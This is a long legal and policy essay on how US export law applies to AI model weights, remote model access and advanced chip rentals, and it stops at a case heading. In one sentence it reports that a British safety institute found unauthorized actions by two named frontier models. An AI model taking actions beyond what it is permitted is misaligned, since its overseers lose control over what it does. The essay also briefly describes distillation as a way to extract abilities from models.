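Suppose three engineers at a San Francisco laboratory were born in China. One now has a green card, one has become a Canadian citizen and works on a visa, and one is still a Chinese citizen on a visa. If a colleague explains the training recipe of an unreleased model to all three, this legally counts as one export to Canada and one to China. Telling the engineer with the green card is not an export, because BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a category that includes many refugees.

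It is less clear when an engineer has received a model's weights. Harvard Law Review notes that when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. An engineer who has permission to open a folder of checkpoints but never does has probably not received the weights, while one who copies a checkpoint to her own machine presumably has. Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is probably a release. A developer might argue that inspecting weights reveals no technology, since nobody learns much by looking at a trillion numbers, but relying on that argument would be risky because whoever has the file can run the model.

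The rule is also hard to apply to shared work. It makes little sense to say that training code a foreign engineer wrote herself was released to her, but her colleagues' changes to the same code could be releases to her. In a lab where dozens of people edit the same code every day, the company would realistically need a license for each foreign engineer on the project who is not exempt.

To get a license, an employer has to describe the specific end use and send a résumé and a letter of explanation. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* suggests mentioning the candidate's "unique" technical skills. BIS's policy is to approve these applications if, among other conditions, its licensing policy for the technology allows approval. This condition could matter a great deal under a control like the June letter, since BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

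Under a rule that applies once training passes a threshold, foreign engineers could work on early checkpoints without a license but might need one for later checkpoints. The laboratory would have to apply months ahead, for a model it had not yet trained. BIS's 2025 rule avoided most of this problem by exempting permanent employees of companies based in the United States and eighteen other places.

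The June letter had no such exemption at first. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix Fable 5's safeguards, but without the exemption, the order may have kept some of the foreign engineers best able to do that from working on the model.

Universities have an easier time because the regulations exempt fundamental research intended for publication. Work on a closed, unreleased model will rarely qualify.

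### Using a model without receiving it

Now suppose the Chinese citizen in San Francisco never handles the weights or the code and only asks the model questions, as a customer would. BIS has never issued a general rule on whether this is an export, but it addressed similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about particular facts:

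- **January 2009:** BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the regulations, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.
- **January 2011:** BIS decided that a cloud company does not need deemed-export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see its customers' controlled data, because the cloud company is not the exporter of that data.
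- **November 2014:** In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that people who use a program on a US server without downloading it do not receive an export of software, even if they work for a foreign government.

The 2011 opinion protects cloud companies more than the AI laboratories that rent their servers. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) points out that, under the 2009 opinion, only the customer could be the exporter and be held responsible if data moved illegally. The laboratory might therefore be held responsible if a cloud company's foreign administrator obtained an unreleased model's weights. Encrypting the stored weights would reduce this risk.

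The service in the 2014 opinion is the closest match to a chatbot, since the user sends data to a server and gets a result back. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". BIS classified model weights as technology in 2025, so the government could argue that the opinion does not settle the question for AI models. Developers could answer that an export of technology still requires somebody to send or release the technology, and that a user who reads a reply never sees the weights, architecture or code.

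Latham & Watkins cautions that the opinions depend on their facts and that BIS never meant them to cover every situation. Even so, companies relied on them for years. In the 2009 opinion, BIS advised that providers of this kind did not need to ask whether their users were foreign, which makes it less surprising that Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones in June 2026.

In Mayer Brown's interpretation of the June letter, the Commerce Department treated API access as a release of the model. The department did not withdraw the earlier opinions, and BIS's *Advisory Opinions* still listed all three in August. Rozenshtein considered the department's legal authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review was more sceptical and said it was "a considerable stretch" to call a prompt and its answer a "release".

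The government's best argument may be distillation, since a foreign company that trains its own model on enough answers could eventually get much of what the weights contain. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat should not count as a deemed export just because its answers could be used for distillation.

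This comparison works for an engineer in San Francisco but less well for a user in Brazil, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. A better objection to the distillation argument is that distillers need a very large number of answers. The argument might therefore justify a control on bulk querying, but it hardly justifies requiring a license before a Canadian hospital asks one question.

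The government might also compare an API key to a software key. Under a BIS rule from December 2024, a key that lets someone use a program needs the same license as the program. But the rule refers to software and hardware, so it fits poorly if the weights count as technology. For passwords and similar access information, BIS requires permission only if the sender knows that sharing them will result in an unauthorised release.

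Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a model's individual answers might count as technology. According to Just Security, frontier models can probably generate export-controlled technical information. If the engineer asked how to make a lathe repeat to 0.8 micrometres and the model produced a method that was not public, the answer might be a deemed export to China. This theory avoids the dispute over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it supports controlling particular answers, whereas the June letter restricted whole models. The developer of an unreleased model also cannot list in advance what controlled information users might get from it.

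### Early customers and foreign testers

If BIS's opinions apply to AI models, a developer can let a company in São Paulo use an unreleased model over a network without exporting it. Installing the weights on that company's own servers would be an export.

Early access often includes documentation or support as well as a login, though. In the 2009 opinion, BIS warned that manuals, instructions and consulting that teach a customer to use the service count as technology if they are not public. Documentation for an unreleased model usually isn't public, so sending it to São Paulo could be an export even if using the model from there is not. Such an export would rarely need a license today, but officials could require one by letter.

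In the same opinion, BIS noted that a US person also needs a license to provide a service they know will directly assist in making chemical or biological weapons, even if nobody exports anything. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the service will do so. This restriction suits future models because BIS does not have to describe the model, but a developer rarely knows what a particular customer will ask.

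The Treasury Department's sanctions can also cover services. Those on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But the sanctions are based on a different statute, so the Commerce Department cannot simply adopt their definition for export controls.

The same distinction between using a model and receiving it applies to foreign government testers. BIS has not published an opinion on AI testing, so the 2014 opinion is the nearest guide. The company had asked about foreign government users running encryption software on a US server, and BIS found no basis for requiring a license. By that reasoning, the UK's AI Security Institute receives no export of software when it tests an unreleased model through an API, even with safeguards switched off. If the developer gives the institute the weights to run on the institute's own secure computers, that is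 an export to the United Kingdom. The developer may also be exporting technology if it explains its training methods to help the testers.

Under the theory behind the June letter, all of this testing could need a license. Officials have some reason to want that control, since an institute testing a model without safeguards has access to more of its hacking ability than an ordinary customer would. But licensing delays could leave dangerous behaviour undiscovered. The British institute found the unauthorized actions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, after the department lifted its controls on Mythos 5.

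### The Remote Access Security Act

A pending bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would settle much of the dispute over remote access. The version that the U.S. House passed would let the government control remote access under ECRA. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

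The definition also covers people inside the United States. If a model runs on a server in Iowa, an engineer in San Francisco has remote access to it, just as a customer in São Paulo does. BIS could therefore require licenses for a laboratory's own foreign staff even if they only query the model.

The bill would also extend the Secretary's power to notify companies individually, so the department would have a stronger legal basis for another letter like the one it sent in June. The bill would not amend section 4817, the emerging-technology provision that the department also cited in June, but the new general power would probably make an amendment unnecessary.

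BIS would still have to decide which items and users to restrict. For a future model, the Secretary would have to judge the risk of a class of models that nobody had trained, and that class would still be hard to describe. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval. This duty covers only regulations, so the department might not have to tell the committees about a private letter.

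The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. A companion bill had reached the Senate in December 2025, and by March 2026 both were before the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging support on June 25 in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the legislation had not become law by the end of that month.

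The bill's sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate version mentions remote access for training models that could help make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But the House definition is broad enough to cover the use of a finished model.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs more authority to regulate remote access. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor, has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains models on advanced chips remotely. Such statements give critics of the June letter only modest support, since a pending bill does not change the law and Congress sometimes clarifies a power that an agency already has. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says that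 ECRA does not "explicitly" address remote access, which leaves room for an implied power. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, but that rule does not settle whether using a model is an export.

### China's narrower definition

China's commerce ministry does not count use of a model over a network as an export, a position closer to BIS's old opinions than to the June letter. This applies to APIs, apps, websites and online software services, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. A Chinese developer could therefore let a foreign company try an unreleased model over a network without an export license.

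The ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This is harder to reconcile with its focus on whether technology leaves China, because a user abroad has a copy of the model file. Officials may consider such versions too weak to matter, but a small model distilled from a strong one can keep much of the larger model's ability at a narrow task.

Defining an export as the transfer of a model's weights makes sense if the main aim is to protect a technological lead, since competitors usually learn more from them than from the model's answers. This definition does less to prevent misuse, because an attacker may need only the answers.

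### Publishing the weights

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, unclassified technology and software fall outside the EAR once someone makes them available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting them on a public website is enough. A foreign company therefore needs no license to download published weights, however capable the model is.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have had a plausible defence under this exclusion, since Fable 5 was widely available. The rule does mention subscriptions open to anyone. But Fable 5's subscribers could only use the model, and they did not receive its weights or the right to redistribute them. The argument would be even weaker for an unreleased model.

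The exclusion can apply shortly before publication. It covers certain material, including datasets and algorithms, that someone submits to foreign reviewers or to researchers doing fundamental research, intending to publish it if it is accepted. A university group that submits a model with a paper might use this provision to share the weights before release. A company that just plans to upload its weights would have more trouble using it, because nobody has to accept the weights for publication.

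Export controls on an open-weight model's weights can work only before release, and even then it is uncertain whether a letter from officials requiring a license could stop the release itself. The weights are subject to the regulations while the developer keeps them private, so officials could require a license to send them to a particular foreign customer. But if the developer posted them for everyone, it could argue that they had become published technology and the letter no longer applied.

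BIS could address that argument by amending the exclusion, as it did for gun files. Some files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm stay subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. A similar exception could cover weights that are ready to run, but BIS would need to define which models it covers. It would also have to act before the developer published the weights, because a later rule could make further sharing illegal but would not retrieve the copies people already had.

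Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The last chokepoint for the weights themselves is the developer's decision to upload them. Officials can act at that point only if they know a release is coming, and US export rules do not require developers to tell them.

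## Controlling the chips and computing power needed to train future models

Officials cannot list a frontier model that nobody has trained, but they can control the data center full of advanced chips that a developer needs to train it. Export law already works this way for the Ohio lathe. BIS requires a license because such a precise lathe can make parts for weapons, even though it doesn't know which parts a foreign buyer will cut, and some of them may not have been designed yet.

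Chips are easier to control than the other things training requires. Data and code are as easy to copy as weights, and skilled engineers can move, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies make the best ones. Before training begins, an official can find out how fast the chips are, how many there are and who will use them, without forecasting what the model will be able to do. The official still has to assume that models trained with a lot of compute are the ones worth controlling. Chip controls are also blunt, because the same chips can train a model to attack power companies or one to design drugs, and refusing a license stops both.

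The United States has restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A license requirement added in November 2023 also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a post on a trade law blog. Renting chips did not require a license, because of BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing. For example, a developer in Hangzhou needed a license to have chips shipped to its own subsidiary in Osaka, but it could rent the same chips from a Japanese company in that city without one.

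### The May 2025 guidance: what is the model for?

BIS first addressed this kind of training in a policy statement on May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned exporters that they may need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if they know both that it will use the chips to train an AI model for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will be used for military intelligence or to help make weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered chips already abroad, if their use changed, and Americans who support such training without exporting anything.

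The statement explained how existing restrictions applied to training, without adding new ones. These restrictions include section 744.22, which the Commerce Department later used against Anthropic. They have no minimum amount of compute, so they can cover a small model trained for a weapons laboratory.

Their weakness is that the exporter has to know the purpose of a model that doesn't exist yet. That is possible if the customer is a military institute, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose when its developer plans it. An army might adopt a commercial chatbot two years after its release, which the chip seller could not have foreseen.

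### Section 744.24: how much, and for whom?

The interim final rule of November 2026 (RIN 0694-AK50) uses a test based on quantity instead of purpose. The Department of Commerce wants it to undermine Chinese and other listed companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the rule uses in place of "artificial intelligence", following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, but in the rule it is only another name for AI, so even an ordinary chatbot is an SI model.

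The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, if it has "knowledge" that:

1. the chips will go into a data center, in any country;
2. the data center will give a company access to a "significant" volume of computing power, directly or indirectly;
3. that company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

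The license is technically for the chips, not for renting access to them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but doesn't entirely overturn it.

Suppose a distributor sells 4,000 chips to a data center company in Osaka that has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them to the Hangzhou developer. If the distributor knows about the deal, it needs a license before it ships. If the Osaka company instead signs the deal a year after the sale, the distributor has done nothing wrong, but the Osaka company then needs a license because the use of the chips has changed. BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

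An exporter cannot escape the knowledge test by deliberately avoiding the facts. The department also expects data centers and chip sellers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. This is easier than finding out what an untrained model is for, because companies have registered addresses and shareholders. But companies can move, and the agent developer Manus might have passed the headquarters test after it moved to Singapore.

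The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos a social media user sees next. The department reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption saves online shops considerable trouble, but it again makes the rule depend on how chips are used, which is hard to judge. A social media company in Beijing could rent 3,000 chips for video recommendations and train a language model on them at night. The data center operator can see how much power the chips draw, but often can't see what they are computing.

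### What 12 million TPP can train

Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, so the Osaka deal for 1,000 chips would exceed it if they were H100s.

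To see what this amount of hardware can train, divide the threshold by 16 bits:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 percent of their top speed, the cluster performs about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that rate it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in BIS's 2025 model-weight rule, so the new limit is strict by that standard.

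It looks looser compared with the Claude models of 2026, most of which used less than 10^26 operations, since the cluster could perform 10^25 in a little over a year. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cluster would need about four months in December 2026 to match a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025, and about three weeks a year later. If efficiency doubles only every 16 months, as the slower estimate has it, the cluster would still need almost four years in December 2026.

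The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how much it uses in total, so a developer can stay below it by training for longer. It might also rent from several companies. The rule addresses this by adding up "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description fits pretraining, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. But in reinforcement learning, separate clusters can generate attempts at tasks and send back little more than text. If the Hangzhou developer rented 11 million TPP from each of four unrelated companies for this purpose, it is unclear whether the sites would count as linked, and each company might not know that the developer was also renting from the others.

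### Models trained out of reach

Section 744.24 restricts who can train a model on American chips abroad. It does not cover a model that an American company trains at home and then sends to foreigners or lets them use. Anthropic could train a successor to Mythos 5 in the United States without exporting any chips, and limits on foreign data centers would not affect who used it. The same rule also removed the only control list entry for model weights, so it ended the direct control on weights while strengthening the indirect control through chips.

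Open weights can also make up for a lack of chips. If an American developer publishes a strong model, the Hangzhou company can download the fully trained model. A cluster just under the threshold could then perform about 1.8 × 10^23 operations of further training in a week, which is plenty for fine-tuning. If the weights are closed, the company can similarly reduce the computing power it needs through distillation, provided it can collect enough of the model's answers.

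The rule also does not cover training inside China on Chinese chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that Chinese laboratories may now train at home and run their models abroad. Running a model for customers also takes chips, and the rule covers this when a Chinese company rents them. But a Malaysian company that runs a Chinese open-weight model for its own customers is arguably not supplying computing power to a Chinese company.

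Some American chips can still enter China legally. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Allowing these sales while restricting rentals may make sense, since a foreign data center may have better chips than those the policy covers. But a developer that cannot rent chips in Osaka may be able to buy slightly worse ones for use in Hangzhou.

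### Doubts about enforcement

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The new threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which draw very roughly one megawatt, so the estimated total is well over a thousand times the threshold. If the true figure is even half that, smuggling matters more than anything a developer could gain by staying just under the threshold.

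The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from the economic research firm Rhodium Group, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, the department's export control bureau. In late November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a license to receive US goods. If the reports are right, the department had a suspect long before it acted, and a new license requirement would not have fixed that delay.

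BIS also has to enforce a rule that it says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department issued the rule without asking for comments first. The department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and data center companies have a lot to ask about, such as how to count linked sites.

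The department has some leverage over other governments. It has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. A country like Malaysia, which wants data centers, has reason to take these threats seriously.

Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story, based on three unnamed people, that Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign computing power before the rules tightened. SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled. Both reports suggest that rented chips were valuable to Chinese developers and that data center companies expect the rule to have an effect. They don't yet show that any developer has lacked computing power, since the rule was less than three weeks old when SemiAnalysis published its figure.

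### The case for the rule

Supporters of tighter controls can concede most of these gaps. They want to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones, and imperfect controls can still do that. Efficiency gains do not refute their argument, because both sides benefit, and the side with more chips can use each new method on a larger scale and run more of the experiments that lead to new methods.

According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favour strict controls believe that AI will soon do much of the work of building its successors, so the United States has limited time to use its advantage in chips. They also argue that American developers can slow down for safety only if Chinese developers slow down too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and other opponents reply that tighter controls push China to make its own chips, and that the United States loses the influence it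 gets from selling to China.

Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 the United States would have 6 times as much computing power as Chinese companies under a looser policy that let those companies rent through large American cloud companies. The ratio would be 12 with strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling and an end to licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips in China.

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
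|---|---|---|
| Looser policy, 2030 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement, 2030 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement gives the larger lead in both columns, but this comparison assumes that the policy doesn't affect Chinese production. If Huang's side is right and strict controls are what make Chinese factories succeed, the relevant comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and a looser policy with slow growth. Both give 5 to 1, so the stricter controls would not have widened the lead by 2030. That is an extreme assumption, since China is trying to make its own chips regardless of US policy. Rhodium Group expects a policy between the two, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

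Doubling the ratio delays a developer only until training becomes twice as efficient, because the developer can then reach the same ability with half the computing power. That takes less than five months if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and sixteen months on the slower estimate. The rule therefore gives officials worried about one dangerous skill roughly that long to test American models that already have the skill and to repair the software those models can break into.

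## What courts may allow: free speech, fair notice and limits on review

No US court appears to have decided whether the government can use export law to control an AI model. The one known lawsuit over the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic ended without a ruling on that question. Lawyers therefore argue mostly from older disputes, especially those over encryption software in the 1990s and a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979. The software and the article already existed when those cases arose, so the cases are a better guide to unreleased models than to future ones.

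### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, Americans needed a license to export strong encryption software. Officials treated posting source code on the internet as an export, because foreigners could download it. Three people sued, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected their code as speech.

Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but required a license for the disk. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. He assumed that source code was speech, but reasoned that officials were regulating what the code could do, not the ideas in it. In 1997, after the President had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back and never ruled on the speech question.

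Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. A trial judge ruled in his favour, as did two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit court of appeals in 1999. The two appeals judges compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations, and objected that officials could refuse a license almost at will. They left open whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher read the decision as denying it protection. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which means the opinion is not binding. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules.

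Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". It also told lower courts to consider what code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The ruling still binds federal courts in four states.

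Under intermediate scrutiny, the test the Sixth Circuit described, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. It must also show that the harm is real, not conjectural. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court applied a similar test to a program that unlocked DVDs. The court found the program partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. *Corley* may be the most useful of these cases for a government that wants to stop someone from posting dangerous weights.

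### Are weights speech?

Programmers can read source code and learn from it, but they can't read model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, uses this difference to argue that weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher agree and compare weights to object code, but they think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them much like other technical text.

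If they are right, a US control on weights alone, like the one BIS issued in 2025, is easier to defend in court than one that also covers training methods. A US rule modeled on China's draft entry for large models, which includes architecture and training know-how, would face a much stronger challenge.

The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't settle whether they are speech. Nobody can read a music file by eye either, and the government could not require a license to publish a song. Rozenshtein's side can answer that a music file reproduces something a person composed, while a model produces answers that nobody has composed yet. An essay on the legal site Lawfare draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling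 interest and the narrowest workable restriction. Few laws survive that test.

The legal scholar Salib argues that a model's output is not protected speech. ChatGPT can produce opinions that neither its maker nor its user holds, so he sees no protected speaker behind them. But he accepts that the First Amendment applies, less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also does not claim that weights lack all First Amendment protection.

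Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the audience's rights, which avoids the problem of finding a speaker. Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and in 1965 the Supreme Court applied that right even to foreign propaganda sent by mail. Barthold also argues that a developer exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and guardrails, much as a social media company does when it arranges posts.

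The audience argument is the better of the two, but it fits export controls poorly. These controls mainly keep things from foreigners, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A court might still ask whether officials could have foreseen that loss.

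A court that found weights partly expressive would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the result would then depend heavily on what the developer wanted to do. Copying a closed model to a server in Dublin publishes nothing, so requiring a license for it hardly burdens speech. Posting open weights for anyone to download looks much more like what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

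For future models, the government would also have trouble showing that the harm is more than conjecture. BIS, for example, published no test results to support its 2025 threshold. Government lawyers could point to *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok and accepted predictions about what China might do with users' data. But Congress had passed that law after years of investigation. An agency's forecast about untrained models would carry less weight, though a court might still accept it if officials showed that earlier models had become more dangerous as they grew.

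### Permission before publication

American courts distinguish between punishing someone for what they published and stopping them from publishing it. They call the second a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. If weights are speech, requiring a developer to get an export license before posting them would be a prior restraint.

Licensing can still be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set conditions for it. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to block a film, it must promptly go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule quickly. In export licensing, by contrast, officials are supposed to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the developer has to wait, and the government never has to ask a judge to approve a refusal.

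*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any regime that licenses weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the regime would then have a fair chance of surviving if courts later decided that weights are speech. Congress could, for example, give officials 30 days to test a model against published criteria and then make them persuade a judge, who could see classified results in private.

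Missing a review deadline is riskier with AI models than with the films in *Freedman v. Maryland*, because a dangerous model's weights can't be recalled once they're online, while the public can still argue about a film after it opens. Since 30 days of testing can miss a lot, Congress might let a judge extend the deadline when early results are worrying, but each extension would make the system look more like an ordinary ban.

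Mark and Scher compare two kinds of law, approval regulation and research classification. Under approval regulation, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or offering access to it over a network. They liken this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. They expect courts to allow it as an "administrative prior restraint", even if models are speech, because the procedure gives developers safeguards. Under research classification, agencies could forbid researchers from publishing certain findings. This would be a "classic prior restraint", and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

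That standard makes classification especially hard to defend for future models. A paper on more efficient training might help someone build a dangerous model in two years, but that threat is hard to call immediate. Approval regulation avoids much of this problem because officials judge a particular model. But Mark and Scher think it needs a new statute, and they worry that agencies make rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Their argument gives little support to the June letter, which came without the procedures that make approval regulation defensible.

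### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article still contained information that was secret under the Atomic Energy Act. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could help bring about nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only curtail the magazine's rights.

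The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

*Progressive* is the closest thing the government has to a precedent for restraining dangerous information that a private person worked out without official secrets. It is weak because it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no higher court reviewed it. The judge was also applying a statute that explicitly covers nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed no such law for AI.

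The judge in that case could at least read the article. A judge considering an unreleased model could look at its test results, which might be better evidence of danger than the earlier judge had. A ban on publishing "any model stronger than Mythos 5" would give a judge nothing to examine. The way the case ended is also a warning to officials that restraining one developer achieves little if another can release an equally capable model a few months later.

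### Fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people under a rule they had no fair chance to understand. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on brief nudity and swearing after the programmes aired. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, partly because a company can ask the agency what a rule means, and less in rules that affect speech.

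A secret scope test would clearly be open to legal challenge if the government punished developers under it without warning. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), officials had designated a type of riflescope a military item but would not reveal how they decided. The Seventh Circuit overturned the exporter's conviction, mainly because prosecutors had not proved that he knew he needed a license. The court also sharply criticized a designation that officials could "put in a desk drawer" until they needed it at trial. A prosecutor who relied on the National Security Agency's classified benchmark would face the same objection.

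ECRA already gives developers some protection in criminal cases, because a violation must be willful. Civil penalties don't require willfulness, and they can reach the greater of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction. The constitutional argument therefore matters most for a developer that made an honest mistake.

The government can largely avoid a vagueness problem by notifying a developer first. Anthropic knew from the June letter which two models were covered and what it could no longer do with them, so a vagueness claim against the letter itself would have been weak. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticizes the settlement for leaving no published standard, and other developers can still make that complaint. The lack of a standard is bad policy, but courts don't usually make an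 agency announce in advance when it will use a power to issue orders.

Anthropic might have done better by demanding a hearing. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the President had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The government could reply that Ralls lost property it already owned, whereas nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners. It could also argue that in an emergency it can act first and hold a hearing later. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what "entitlement" a developer has and when it begins. A developer with only a training plan has much less to lose than one with a finished model, which is plainly property.

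A rule based on a model's abilities can be fair even though the developer cannot apply it before training ends, because export controls restrict sending the weights abroad and the developer can test them first. The rule is harder to defend when a developer tested a model, found it harmless and sent copies abroad before anyone discovered what it could do. A fine would then punish the developer for something nobody knew. BIS could avoid this by covering only models that the exporter knows, or has reason to know, have the restricted ability. That would protect careful developers, but it would also give others a reason not to test thoroughly.

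### Legion LegalTech v. United States

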